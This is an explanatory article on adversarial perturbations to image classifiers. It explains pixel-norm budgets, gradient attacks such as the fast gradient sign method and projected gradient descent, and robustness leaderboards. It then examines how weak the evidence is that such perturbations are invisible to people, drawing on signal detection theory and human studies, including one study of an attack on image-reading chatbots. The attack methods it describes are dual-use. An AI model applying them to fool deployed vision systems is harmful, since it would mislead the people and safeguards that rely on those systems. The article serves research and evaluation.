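# The evidence behind claims that adversarial perturbations are imperceptible

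## Adversarial perturbations, budgets and the claim that people cannot see them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that an attacker has calculated to make an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories, choose the wrong category. Researchers have mostly studied small changes. For example, an altered photograph of a school bus still looks like a school bus at a glance, but the classifier labels it an ostrich. Thousands of papers on such changes have appeared since 2013, and many describe the changes as imperceptible.

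### Images as lists of numbers

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers for the intensities of red, green and blue. Each number occupies 8 bits of memory, so it ranges from 0 to 255. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used test collection of small photographs, have 32×32 pixels, and each is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide every number by 255 to make the scale run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255, or about 0.004.

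The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, or clean, image, value by value. If a red value is 120 in the clean image and 126 in the altered image, the perturbation at that point is +6. The perturbation is also a list of 3,072 numbers, some positive and some negative. To call it small, one has to reduce the list to a single number, using a formula called a norm.

Two norms dominate the literature. L∞ (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any one value, whatever happens to the others. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to 3,072 dimensions. An attacker's budget, written ε, is the largest norm that the perturbation may have. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ of 8/255, under which each of the 3,072 values may move up or down by as many as 8 steps. If all of them move by the full 8, the L2 size on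 the 0–1 scale is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Another common budget for the same images is an L2 of 0.5, and the two budgets admit quite different perturbations:

| Change to a 32×32 colour image | L∞ | L2 | Within L∞ 8/255? | Within L2 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 0.031 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| Every value moves by 2 steps | 0.008 | 0.43 | yes | yes |
| One value moves by 127 steps | 0.498 | 0.50 | no | yes |

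Unlike L∞, L2 also depends on the size of the image. In an image of 224×224 pixels, a common size for larger photographs, moving every value by only 4 steps produces an L2 of about 6.1. An L2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without the image size.

### How an attacker searches within a budget

At an L∞ budget of 8/255, each colour value in an image has up to 17 possible settings, from 8 steps below the clean value to 8 steps above. That allows up to about 10^3,780 candidate images for one CIFAR-10 image, which is too many to test. Attackers instead use the classifier's calculations to find one that it misclassifies.

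Developers train a classifier by using gradients to adjust the network so that its loss falls. The loss is a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct category a low probability. An attacker keeps the network fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the image's 3,072 values, this gradient shows whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.

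Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the one-step fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. They also explained why such small movements are enough. In a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With ε at 8/255 and n at 3,072, the shift is about 96m. If each value instead moves by ε in a random direction, the movements mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 1.74m when the weights are all of similar size. Both perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms, but the first moves the output about 55 times as far. Deep networks are not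 simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the method to work.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested the one-step method on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 categories. The method roughly halved a strong classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets tried, which began at 2 pixel-value steps out of 255.

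They also described an iterative attack. It moves every value by one step, recomputes the gradient and moves again, and after each move it pulls any value outside the budget back in. With a budget of 8, a clean value of 120 must end up between 112 and 128, and a clean value of 250 between 242 and 255, since no pixel can exceed 255. Their rule prescribes ten rounds for that budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the general form of this procedure, projected gradient descent, and started it from random points inside the budget. For a handful of images, they repeated the search from 100,000 starting points each. The searches ended at many different altered images but at nearly the same loss, which they took as a sign that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better. Their experiments support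 this conjecture but do not prove it.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim that a classifier resists attack is meaningless without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier's new answer would be correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to make the classifier choose any wrong category or one particular wrong category. The attacker may have full knowledge of the network or may only be able to submit images and see the answers. Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make to the image.

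In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker can change the image only within a budget, with the size of the change measured by a norm. An unrestricted attack has no pixel-norm budget, so the attacker might, for instance, recolour the image or regenerate it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

Researchers have given different reasons for limiting perturbations by a norm. Mądry and colleagues wrote that they chose the set of allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity" between images, and they named better notions of such similarity as a direction for future research. Carlini and colleagues instead relied on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the true category unchanged. A change can meet that condition and still be visible, as when a smudge runs across a picture of a cat. Carlini and colleagues also granted that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited"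 and a poor match for real threats. They defended it as precise enough to support cumulative work, and added that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy under a given threat model as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly for every perturbation in the allowed set. If a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 clean images right, and an attack finds perturbations within the budget that break 2,500 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 65%. The true figure cannot be higher, but it could be lower, since a stronger attack might break more. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers report an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues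 (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be less robust than their inventors reported.

A robustness leaderboard is a public table that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy under one fixed threat model. The recurring example below is RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues run. Its CIFAR-10 tables use the two budgets compared above, L∞ of 8/255 and L2 of 0.5, and its ImageNet table uses an L∞ of 4/255. The leading CIFAR-10 entry they printed at L∞ 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%.

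No step in that calculation involves a person looking at a picture.

### Why invisibility became part of the claim

People were fooling classifiers before anyone worried about whether the changes were visible. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to work on spam filters in 2004. Spammers misspelled words that the filters associated with spam and added innocent ones, and the message only had to remain readable to the recipient. From 2005, spammers also put their text in attached images. When filters became able to extract that text, spammers added random noise to the images, which was easy to see but did them no harm.

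The idea that the change should be invisible began with image recognition. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a strong classifier labelled correctly and found small perturbations that changed the label. Goodfellow and colleagues, summarising the result a year later, wrote that the altered ImageNet images were so close to the originals that the difference was "indistinguishable to the human eye".

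Much of the argument depended on people being unable to see the changes. Visible changes would only have shown that classifiers do badly on defaced pictures, which was already known. Because the pictures looked the same, the finding suggested that a network with excellent test scores was not recognizing objects the way people do. Computer-vision researchers at the time often used the distance between two images' features inside a network to approximate how different the images look to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this practice is hard to defend if a network puts two images with no measurable visual difference in different categories.

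Goodfellow and colleagues also argued, without appealing to human vision, that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input, because an 8-bit image discards differences finer than 1/255 of the range. This argument supports an L∞ limit, since the L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. But it covers only changes that the storage format would lose, and a budget of 8/255 is eight times the size of one storage step.

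Gilmer and colleagues point out that the 2013 finding had no security motivation, and that Goodfellow and colleagues meant the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. By 2016, Kurakin and colleagues were presenting adversarial perturbations as a security threat. They opened by describing modifications so subtle that "a human observer does not even notice", then turned to the danger of attacks on working systems. In one of their hypothetical cases, an attacker puts very faint markings on a face so that a person would still recognise its owner but a face-recognition system would identify somebody else. The threat now included an imagined inspector who looks at the altered input, sees nothing wrong and lets it through.

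Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a perturbation that nobody could tell from the original, and reported that they could not find a compelling example. People who stream a pirated boxing match will put up with obvious cropping, and somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The group allowed that a less noticeable attack often helps, because it may go undetected for longer or be easier to deny, but this was not required in any of their examples. Ian Goodfellow, a member of the group, added a note that work on small perturbations remains useful basic research whatever its bearing on security.

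Whether people can see the change matters for two reasons. In comparisons of machine and human vision, an invisible change makes the contrast stark. In security, invisibility matters only to the extent that a person is checking the input. Neither reason makes invisibility part of the definition of an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is often cited for the term, but later researchers credit Goodfellow with a broader definition: inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) lists the belief that such images are imperceptible by definition as a common misunderstanding.

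Writers still described adversarial perturbations as imperceptible in 2024. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) starts from the premise that digital attacks allow perturbations "imperceptible to human eyes", and makes the same claim for printed or displayed objects based on small L∞ norms. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) introduces the subject to general readers through changes "that a human wouldn't even notice", and mentions that attacks can succeed when no pixel value changes by more than 2 on a 0–255 scale.

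### What researchers offer in support

Researchers who call a perturbation imperceptible generally rely on one or more of four kinds of support. The most familiar is an example figure that shows the clean image beside the altered one so that readers can judge for themselves. The best-known pair shows a panda that a network relabels as a gibbon. Many researchers instead adopt a budget from earlier work, such as 8/255, and treat any perturbation within it as too small to see. Others report an image-quality metric, which is a formula or trained network that scores how similar two images look. SSIM, for example, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, while LPIPS compares the internal features of a neural network. Some researchers run experiments in which they show people clean and altered images and count how often the observers can tell which is which.

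## What "imperceptible" can mean

Whether any of this support is good enough depends on what the researcher is claiming, and the word "imperceptible" covers at least four claims about an altered image:

- No side-by-side discrimination: people cannot tell the altered image from the clean one when they can see both.
- No single-image detection: people who know that some images are altered cannot judge whether this one is, without seeing the clean version.
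- No unprompted notice: people see nothing odd in the image when nobody has told them that images may be altered.
- Label preservation: the altered image still shows what the clean one showed, whether or not the change is visible.

These claims suit different situations. Side-by-side discrimination matters when someone can compare the picture with the original, as a newspaper's picture desk might. Single-image detection matters to a moderator who suspects tampering but has only the uploaded picture. Someone scrolling past the picture on a phone would have to notice the perturbation unprompted. Label preservation is enough for pirates streaming a boxing match, whose viewers may tolerate visible changes.

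Gilmer and colleagues made similar distinctions in 2018 when they listed what an attacker might be allowed to do. They called the strictest case an "indistinguishable perturbation" to emphasise the comparison with the starting image. A "content-preserving perturbation" can be as obvious as the attacker likes, as long as it preserves the content. A "non-suspicious input" only has to look real. In one of their examples, guards at an entrance watch for anything odd but do not know the faces of banned people. A disguise succeeds if it looks like an ordinary uncovered face, because the guards have no original to compare it with.

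### How the four claims relate

The claim that people cannot tell an altered image from the clean one side by side is the strongest, and the other three follow from it. If people could pick out altered images shown one at a time, even slightly better than by chance, they could also beat chance side by side by judging each picture separately and choosing the more suspicious one. Observers who fail when they are looking for alterations should also fail when they are not looking. Label preservation follows as well, because if people saw a different object in the altered image, they could use that difference to tell the two apart.

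All of this assumes the same viewing conditions. Somebody with one second to compare two photographs may miss a flaw that somebody else finds by studying one photograph for a minute. Gilmer and colleagues likewise argue that indistinguishability depends on how much time observers have and whether they are motivated to look for differences.

The converse implications do not hold, as attacks that recolour an image show. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) observe in *SCOOTER* that a background wall looks natural in many colours, but a person or the sky looks natural in few. If an attacker turns a beige wall pale green, anyone with the original will see the change at once, but without the original the picture is unremarkable even to someone searching for alterations.

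Faint grain on a smooth sky is harder to classify. It is easy to see beside the original because a smooth area has no texture to hide it. An observer who has only the altered picture may also see the grain, but cameras produce grain too, particularly in poor light. Whether the observer can tell that the picture was altered depends on how grainy the unaltered photographs in the same collection are.

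Grey specks that an attack adds around a handwritten digit are easy to see because the background is usually blank. The digit remains readable, so the attack preserves its correct label. An unprompted viewer would probably notice the specks but might blame a dirty scanner rather than suspect an attack.

The table below gives the expected results in these cases, with two extreme cases for comparison. The entries come from reasoning, not experiments.

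| Altered image | Visible beside the original? | Detectable alone, by somebody looking for it? | Noticed unprompted? | Label preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value moved by one step | no | no | no | yes |
| Wall recoloured plausibly | yes | hardly | no | yes |
| Faint grain on a smooth sky | yes | depends on the clean photographs | rarely | yes |
| Grey specks around a digit | yes | yes | probably | yes |
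| Cat photograph replaced by a genuine dog photograph | yes | no | no | no |

Single-image detection and label preservation have to be separate claims because an attacker without a pixel budget can produce a picture that looks entirely genuine but no longer matches its original label, as in the last row.

Some experiments do not fit under a single claim. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a study in which 330 people recruited online saw an unaltered image and one altered at 8/255, then judged a series of single images. This tests single-image detection, and it cannot measure unprompted notice because the participants had just learned what to look for. But each set of 50 images contained ten pictures in five versions, one clean and four altered at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. A participant could therefore compare a picture with a version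 seen a few screens earlier, which brings the task closer to side-by-side discrimination. The results may overstate how well people do when they have never seen the picture before.

### Every case or the average case

The claim that people cannot see the perturbation also doesn't specify which perturbations, images and people it covers. Depending on these details, it can be plainly false or quite believable.

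The claim that every perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 is invisible is false. An area of plain grey sky might have the value 128 in every pixel, and an attacker with that budget could write a word across it in letters of 136 on a background of 120. On a typical screen the letters would emit about 30% more light than their surroundings and would be easy to read. The perturbations that one particular attack produces, which often look like fine noise, may still be hard to see. Human studies nearly always test the output of particular attacks, so they can support only this narrower claim.

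Universal claims about label preservation are easier to believe. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe a photograph of bananas that a standard network will label as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, depending on the perturbation, within an L∞ budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale). They conjecture that no perturbation of that size could make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile, but concede that, strictly speaking, this is unknown.

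Averaging over images raises a similar problem. If people catch 42% of altered images, they might have a 42% chance of catching each one, or they might always catch the same 42% and never the rest. The second pattern is quite plausible, because changes are easier to see in a smooth sky than in busy foliage. For indistinguishable perturbations, Gilmer and colleagues assume that the attacker must work with a randomly chosen image, in which case the average is the relevant figure. But an attacker who can choose the image needs only a few on which the change is invisible.

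People also differ in what they notice. A scientific comparison between networks and human vision can reasonably rest on the typical observer, but in a security setting the attacker has to get past everyone who looks. If each of ten viewers independently has a 5% chance of noticing a perturbation, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. Researchers also choose which observers to count. Fazlija and colleagues exclude people who fail a colour-vision test, because they expect colour-blind observers to make recolouring attacks look less visible than they are.

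### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose researchers show people a mixture of clean and altered images, one at a time, and the people call 42% of the altered ones altered. This hit rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that the same people call altered. If they also call 42% of clean images altered, their answers don't distinguish altered images from clean ones. If they call only 10% of clean images altered, they can clearly see some difference.

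Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory. The theory's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes how well people can tell two states of the world apart from how cautiously they respond, and notes that simple accuracy mixes the two. In the standard model, each image gives the observer an impression of how altered it looks, and these impressions vary from image to image. Impressions of clean and altered images form two bell curves with the same spread, but the curve for altered images is centred higher. The observer says "altered" whenever the impression passes their own cut-off. A cautious observer sets a higher cut-off than a suspicious one, and so has fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

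Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The formula, which also appears in the University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, a handout for postgraduates, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. In the example, z(0.42) is −0.20. With 42% false alarms, d′ is −0.20 − (−0.20) = 0, and the observers cannot tell altered images from clean ones. With 10% false alarms, z(0.10) is −1.28, and d′ is about 1.08.

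### Forced choice

Another way to deal with cautious and suspicious observers is to stop them from setting the cut-off themselves. In a two-image forced-choice test, the observer sees one altered and one clean image and must say which is altered, without the option of answering "neither" or "not sure". Someone who can't see the change has to guess and will be right about half the time, which gives researchers a known baseline.

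Sensitivity also predicts the result of such a test. The observer chooses the image that gives the stronger impression of alteration. The difference between two independent impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the altered image wins with probability

share correct = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. A d′ of 1.08 gives Φ(0.76), or about 78%.

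| False alarms, with 42% hits | d′ | Share correct, one image at a time | Predicted share correct, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 1.08 | 66% | 78% |
| 2% | 1.85 | 70% | 90% |

The figures in the third column are calculated for equal numbers of clean and altered images. The last two rows look more alike in that column than they are, because a cautious observer dismisses many correct suspicions.

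The bottom row comes close to a published result. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes M-Attack-V2, an attack on chatbots that accept images. The researchers showed people 25 clean and 25 altered images and asked them to label each one. With a budget of 16 steps, participants identified 42% of the altered images, and the paper emphasises the 58% that passed the human check. But participants also labelled 98% of the clean images correctly, a false-alarm rate of about 2%, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.85. With a budget of 8 steps, the hit rate was 27.4% and the false-alarm rate 6.9%, which gives a d′ of about 0.88 and a predicted 73% correct in a forced choice. In both conditions, participants were cautious about calling an image altered, but they could detect some of the changes.

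These conversions are rough. A false-alarm rate of 2% amounts to one mistake for every two participants, and if it were really 4%, d′ would fall to 1.55. Averaging rates over people with different cut-offs also tends to underestimate d′. The formula applies to an observer who judges each picture separately, and someone who can directly compare two versions of the same photograph may notice much more.

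Asking observers which of two versions of a photograph is altered can make an obvious change look undetectable if they have no reference for the original. If one version shows a beige wall and the other a green wall, an observer sees immediately that they differ but has no idea which wall was recoloured, and would score 50%. A test of side-by-side discrimination therefore has to identify the original. For instance, researchers can show a marked clean image with two candidates and ask which candidate matches it.

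Several published tests resemble a forced choice but omit one of its requirements. *IAP* (2025) presents an attack confined to one patch of the image. In its test, 28 people with a machine-learning background looked at pairs of clean and altered images and could answer that the left one was altered, the right one, both or neither. They picked the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs, against 94.5% for a comparison attack, and the researchers called the new patches highly imperceptible. But participants who faintly suspected one image could still answer that neither was altered. The 4.2% is therefore good evidence that participants rarely saw a patch clearly enough to report it, but weak evidence that they would have done no better than guessing if forced to choose.

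The M-Attack-V2 paper reports a second test in which ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks. Participants were told that exactly half the images were altered and asked to pick out those 20, though all 40 were altered. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the selection rates for the four attacks (84%, 54%, 30% and 32%) had to average 50% however visible the changes were. The rates rank the attacks against each other but don't measure how visible any of them is.

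A near-chance score does not by itself show that a change is invisible. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a study with 30 pairs of face photographs at each perturbation budget. At 8/255, volunteers found the altered image 60.8% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.39 if the task was a true forced choice. At 4/255, the paper reports a "Z-score" of −0.39 and concludes that the images were perceptually indistinguishable. Its score at 8/255 is 0.28, which is very close to the z value for 60.8%. If both scores were calculated this way, the score at 4/255 corresponds to about 35% correct, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than failure to see the change may have affected the answers. Even a score of exactly 50% on a few dozen pairs would be compatible with a modest real ability to detect the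 change. A claim of invisibility therefore needs an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is smaller than a stated margin.

### Just noticeable differences

In experiments, the share of correct forced choices usually climbs smoothly from 50% towards 100% as the perturbation grows, so there is seldom a sharp threshold below which a change is invisible. The just noticeable difference is the perturbation size at which that share reaches a level the researchers have chosen, commonly 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

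An invented example shows how the just noticeable difference depends on the chosen mark. Suppose that d′ grows in proportion to the budget and reaches 1 at 4 steps out of 255. The forced-choice formula then predicts 64% correct at 2 steps, 76% at 4 and 92% at 8. The just noticeable difference is 1.4 steps with a 60% mark, 3.8 steps with a 75% mark and 7.2 steps with a 90% mark, although the observers' eyesight is the same in all three cases. At half the 75% threshold, they would still be right about 63% of the time. A perturbation below the just noticeable difference is therefore harder to see than an agreed level, but an observer with many images may still detect that an attacker is at work.

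Results also depend on how perceptibility is measured. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues) defines the just noticeable difference, for one image and one direction of change, as the point where an average observer starts to perceive a difference. A direction is a fixed pattern of pixel changes that can be made stronger or weaker. Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen the change until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, which they had to remember but could return to. This method is quick and yields a separate threshold for each pattern. But each participant decides what counts as "just noticeable", so a cautious person will have a higher threshold than a bold one with the same eyesight.

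### Published definitions

Definitions in the literature differ in all these respects, and the most common one involves no observer. The standard formal version, given by Wichmann and Geirhos, requires only that the perturbation stay within the budget and that the network answer wrongly. They also observe that such perturbations are often too small to see, but this is not part of the definition. Sen and colleagues argue that much of the attack literature nonetheless treats the images within the budget as exactly those that people cannot tell from the original.

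Other papers define imperceptibility by what people can detect but measure something else. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, defines it as the difficulty humans have in detecting a perturbation. The survey lists four image-quality scores as measures and says researchers "sometimes" add human studies. *RAID* (2025), which describes a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, is stricter. It reports two such scores but does not call its perturbations imperceptible at any budget, on the ground that low measured distortion is not evidence that people cannot see a change.

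Fazlija and colleagues give the most explicit definition, which is for attacks without a pixel-norm budget. They found that earlier benchmarks and competitions informally required that people not perceive the altered image "on its own" as modified, which is the single-image claim. In their formal version, people rate images for signs of modification, and the average ratings of altered and clean images may differ by no more than a tolerance, Δ. A separate condition requires that the label most people give stay the same. An image with a plausibly recoloured wall can satisfy both conditions.

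Altered images are compared with the collection the clean images came from, so they don't have to be perfect photographs. Many ImageNet photographs are old, badly lit or low in resolution, and a perturbation can still count as imperceptible if the altered image has the same faults. A grainy sky therefore counts against an attack only if it makes the altered images look more tampered with than the clean ones.

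The strictness of the definition depends on Δ. In their own studies, Fazlija and colleagues use a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real) and a Δ of 0.2, which they based on how much the average rating of clean images varied when they resampled their data. If individual ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 0.2 would be a d′ of 0.2, or about 56% correct in a forced choice. That is a demanding standard for the average image but a looser one for any particular image. An attack that left 95% of its images looking untouched and lowered the ratings of the other 5% from +1 to −2 would pass, because the average would shift by only 0.15.

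## Example figures and inherited budgets

Many researchers who call a perturbation imperceptible never test it on human viewers. They print an example, keep the perturbation within a budget from earlier work, or, often, do both. Either can support a claim about visibility, but usually a much narrower one than "imperceptible" suggests.

### The panda

Goodfellow and colleagues published the field's best-known example in 2014. It shows a photograph of a panda, a pattern of noise, and the sum of the two, which the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labels a gibbon. In the caption they called the added noise "imperceptibly small" and gave ε as 0.007.

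The panda's perturbation of 0.007 is probably measured on a scale from −1 to 1, where one 8-bit pixel step is 2/255, or 0.0078. That makes the perturbation about 0.9 of a step. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be 0.007 × 255, or about 1.8 steps. The caption does not state the range, but Goodfellow and colleagues explained that 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet has converted the pixel values to real numbers, which fits the −1 to 1 scale. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, which Goodfellow later co-wrote, also supports this inference. It describes the perturbation as smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, and therefore impossible to save in a standard 8-bit PNG file, which would be false if 0.007 were on a 0–1 scale.

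The remark about PNG files concerns storage, not eyesight, although it is meant to explain why the change is imperceptible. The files hold only whole numbers, so software has to round. If a clean value of 120 should become 120.9, software that rounds to the nearest whole number saves 121, and software that drops the fraction saves 120. A saved copy therefore contains either a slightly larger perturbation than the one GoogLeNet received or a mixture of full-step changes and unchanged values. Most screens also display 8 bits per colour, so readers of the paper have probably never seen the exact image that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon.

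Commonly used budgets are several times larger. The last column below shows how much more light a mid-grey pixel (value 128) emits on a typical screen when an attack raises it by the full budget.

| Perturbation | Steps out of 255 | Multiple of the panda's | Extra light from a mid-grey pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 4.5 | 7% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 9 | 14% |
| 16/255 | 16 | 18 | 30% |

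The panda figure is decent evidence that a particular change of about one step is hard to see, but it provides no evidence about changes of 8 steps. Sen and colleagues later tested people on a panda photograph with the same type of perturbation and found that participants began to notice it at about 4 steps.

Goodfellow and colleagues relied on invisibility for only part of their paper. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used an ε of 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, or about 64 steps. They argued that these perturbations preserve the label, because each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate large changes in grey level, and because people read the altered digits without difficulty. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, but on images they had preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this isn't a tenth of the pixel range. The paper's three values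 of ε are on different scales and can't be compared directly.

### What readers can learn from a figure

Authors choose which examples to show. If an attack leaves visible marks on 90% of images, an author who wants three clean-looking examples will find about three in the first 30 images, and the figure will look the same as one from an attack that never leaves a mark. Authors can do this without meaning to mislead anyone, since it is natural to illustrate a paper with pictures that came out well.

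The main experiments in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, the 2026 paper on M-Attack-V2, use a budget of 16 steps, but the example images in the body of the paper use a budget of 8. The researchers call these examples representative and print images at both budgets in an appendix. Still, someone who reads only the main text will judge visibility from images at a budget of 8 and the success rate from experiments at 16.

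Random selection would remove the problem of choice, and then the number of examples would matter. Suppose that a share p of all the altered images have a visible change. The chance that n randomly chosen images all look unchanged is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Randomly chosen images, none visibly changed | Share of all images that could still be visibly changed |
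|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 6 | up to 39% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 102 | up to 3% |

A figure with three examples that show no visible change is therefore compatible with an attack that visibly alters most images, even if the author picked them blindly. With ten such examples, the attack could still visibly alter about a quarter of images. The calculation also assumes that the viewer notices every visible change, so the limits are too optimistic if the viewer is inattentive.

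Researchers in this field sample images randomly to measure how well an attack works. For their experiments with printed photographs, Kurakin and colleagues randomly selected 102 images for each attack and budget to measure average performance, and ran separate tests on images they had filtered in advance. If a few observers had inspected the same 102 images and found no changes, the researchers could have estimated that less than about 3% of such images had changes visible to those observers. Most example figures come with no comparable test.

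The caption also usually identifies the altered image, and often describes the change as imperceptible, before the reader has looked. A reader who expects to see nothing may glance at the pair and move on, while one who knows which image is altered may imagine a little grain in it. In both cases, the reader never gives an answer that could be wrong, so hit and false-alarm rates can't be calculated.

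The images in a paper are rarely the images that the classifier received. Kurakin and colleagues studied how such changes affect a perturbation. They saved sheets of clean and altered pictures as lossless PNG files, converted the sheets to PDF with the default settings, and printed them on an office printer that scaled each page to fit the paper. They then photographed the printouts with a phone and fed the cropped pictures back to the classifier. They measured the damage with a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right again after such a transformation. In the 2024 paper *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, which repeats the experiment with six pictures, distortion from printing is the main obstacle to a working attack. A reader who prints a paper puts its example figures through much of the same process, and printing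 that weakens a perturbation enough for the classifier to get the image right may well make the perturbation harder for a person to see.

Shrinking a picture can have a similar effect. If a photograph 299 pixels wide appears in a column at a width of about 100, each displayed pixel averages roughly nine original ones. Independent changes of 8 steps up or down would then mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of 8/√9, or about 2.7 steps. Real adversarial perturbations cancel less completely. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, observe that much of such a perturbation often survives blurring. Enlarging a picture makes noise easier to see. A 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image printed several centimetres wide has pixels about a millimetre across, and noise that would be lost in a small thumbnail becomes a pattern of coloured squares.

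Figures are more useful for showing that a change is visible than for showing that it is imperceptible, because one clear example refutes the claim that people can never see it. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) contains CIFAR-10 images altered by 16 and by 30 steps. The researchers chose 16 as a limit because, they say, larger perturbations become visible. But they describe the change in their own 16-step example as "barely detectable", which suggests that they could see it.

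### How often researchers give a reason

When a paper has no example figure, or doesn't rely much on the one it has, it usually supports the claim of imperceptibility with its norm and budget. In 2020, Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 recent papers to find out why researchers use norms. They found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, measured perturbations with pixel norms. Of these 27, 20% (five or six papers) assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, 50% (13 or 14) used norms because other papers did, and the rest (about eight) gave no justification.

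This survey is small. Sen and colleagues report it in two sentences, without listing the papers or explaining how they chose them, and classifying a paper's reasons takes some judgement. It also doesn't cover practice after 2020. But other researchers copy highly cited papers, and if half of those papers had themselves copied their choice of norm, the number of papers that use a norm is weak evidence of whether it is good. Sen and colleagues add that many researchers readily admit to using norms for mathematical convenience.

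The count concerns the choice of norm, not the size of the budget. A researcher might have a good reason to limit the largest change to any pixel value but no reason to set that limit at 8 steps.

### Where the budgets came from

The earliest attack on image classifiers, by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, had no budget. It searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2, that would change the label, so the perturbation's size was a result of the experiment. The fast gradient sign method requires a fixed size, because the attacker has to choose ε before running it.

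Kurakin and colleagues set an influential upper limit on perturbation size in July 2016. They tried perturbations of 2 to 128 steps on ImageNet photographs, then restricted their remaining experiments to 16 steps or fewer. They wrote that people perceive perturbations of that size only as "a small noise (if perceived at all)", and that attacks within the limit still produce many errors.

The errors cannot explain why the limit was 16. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported a few months later that one of their iterative attacks cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 5.5% with a limit of 4, and to 0.7% with a limit of 16, so an attacker gained little from the higher limit. The case for 16 therefore depends on how the noise looks, and their evidence for that was their own impression and some sample images in an appendix. They allowed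 that people might see the noise, and claimed only that it would look small.

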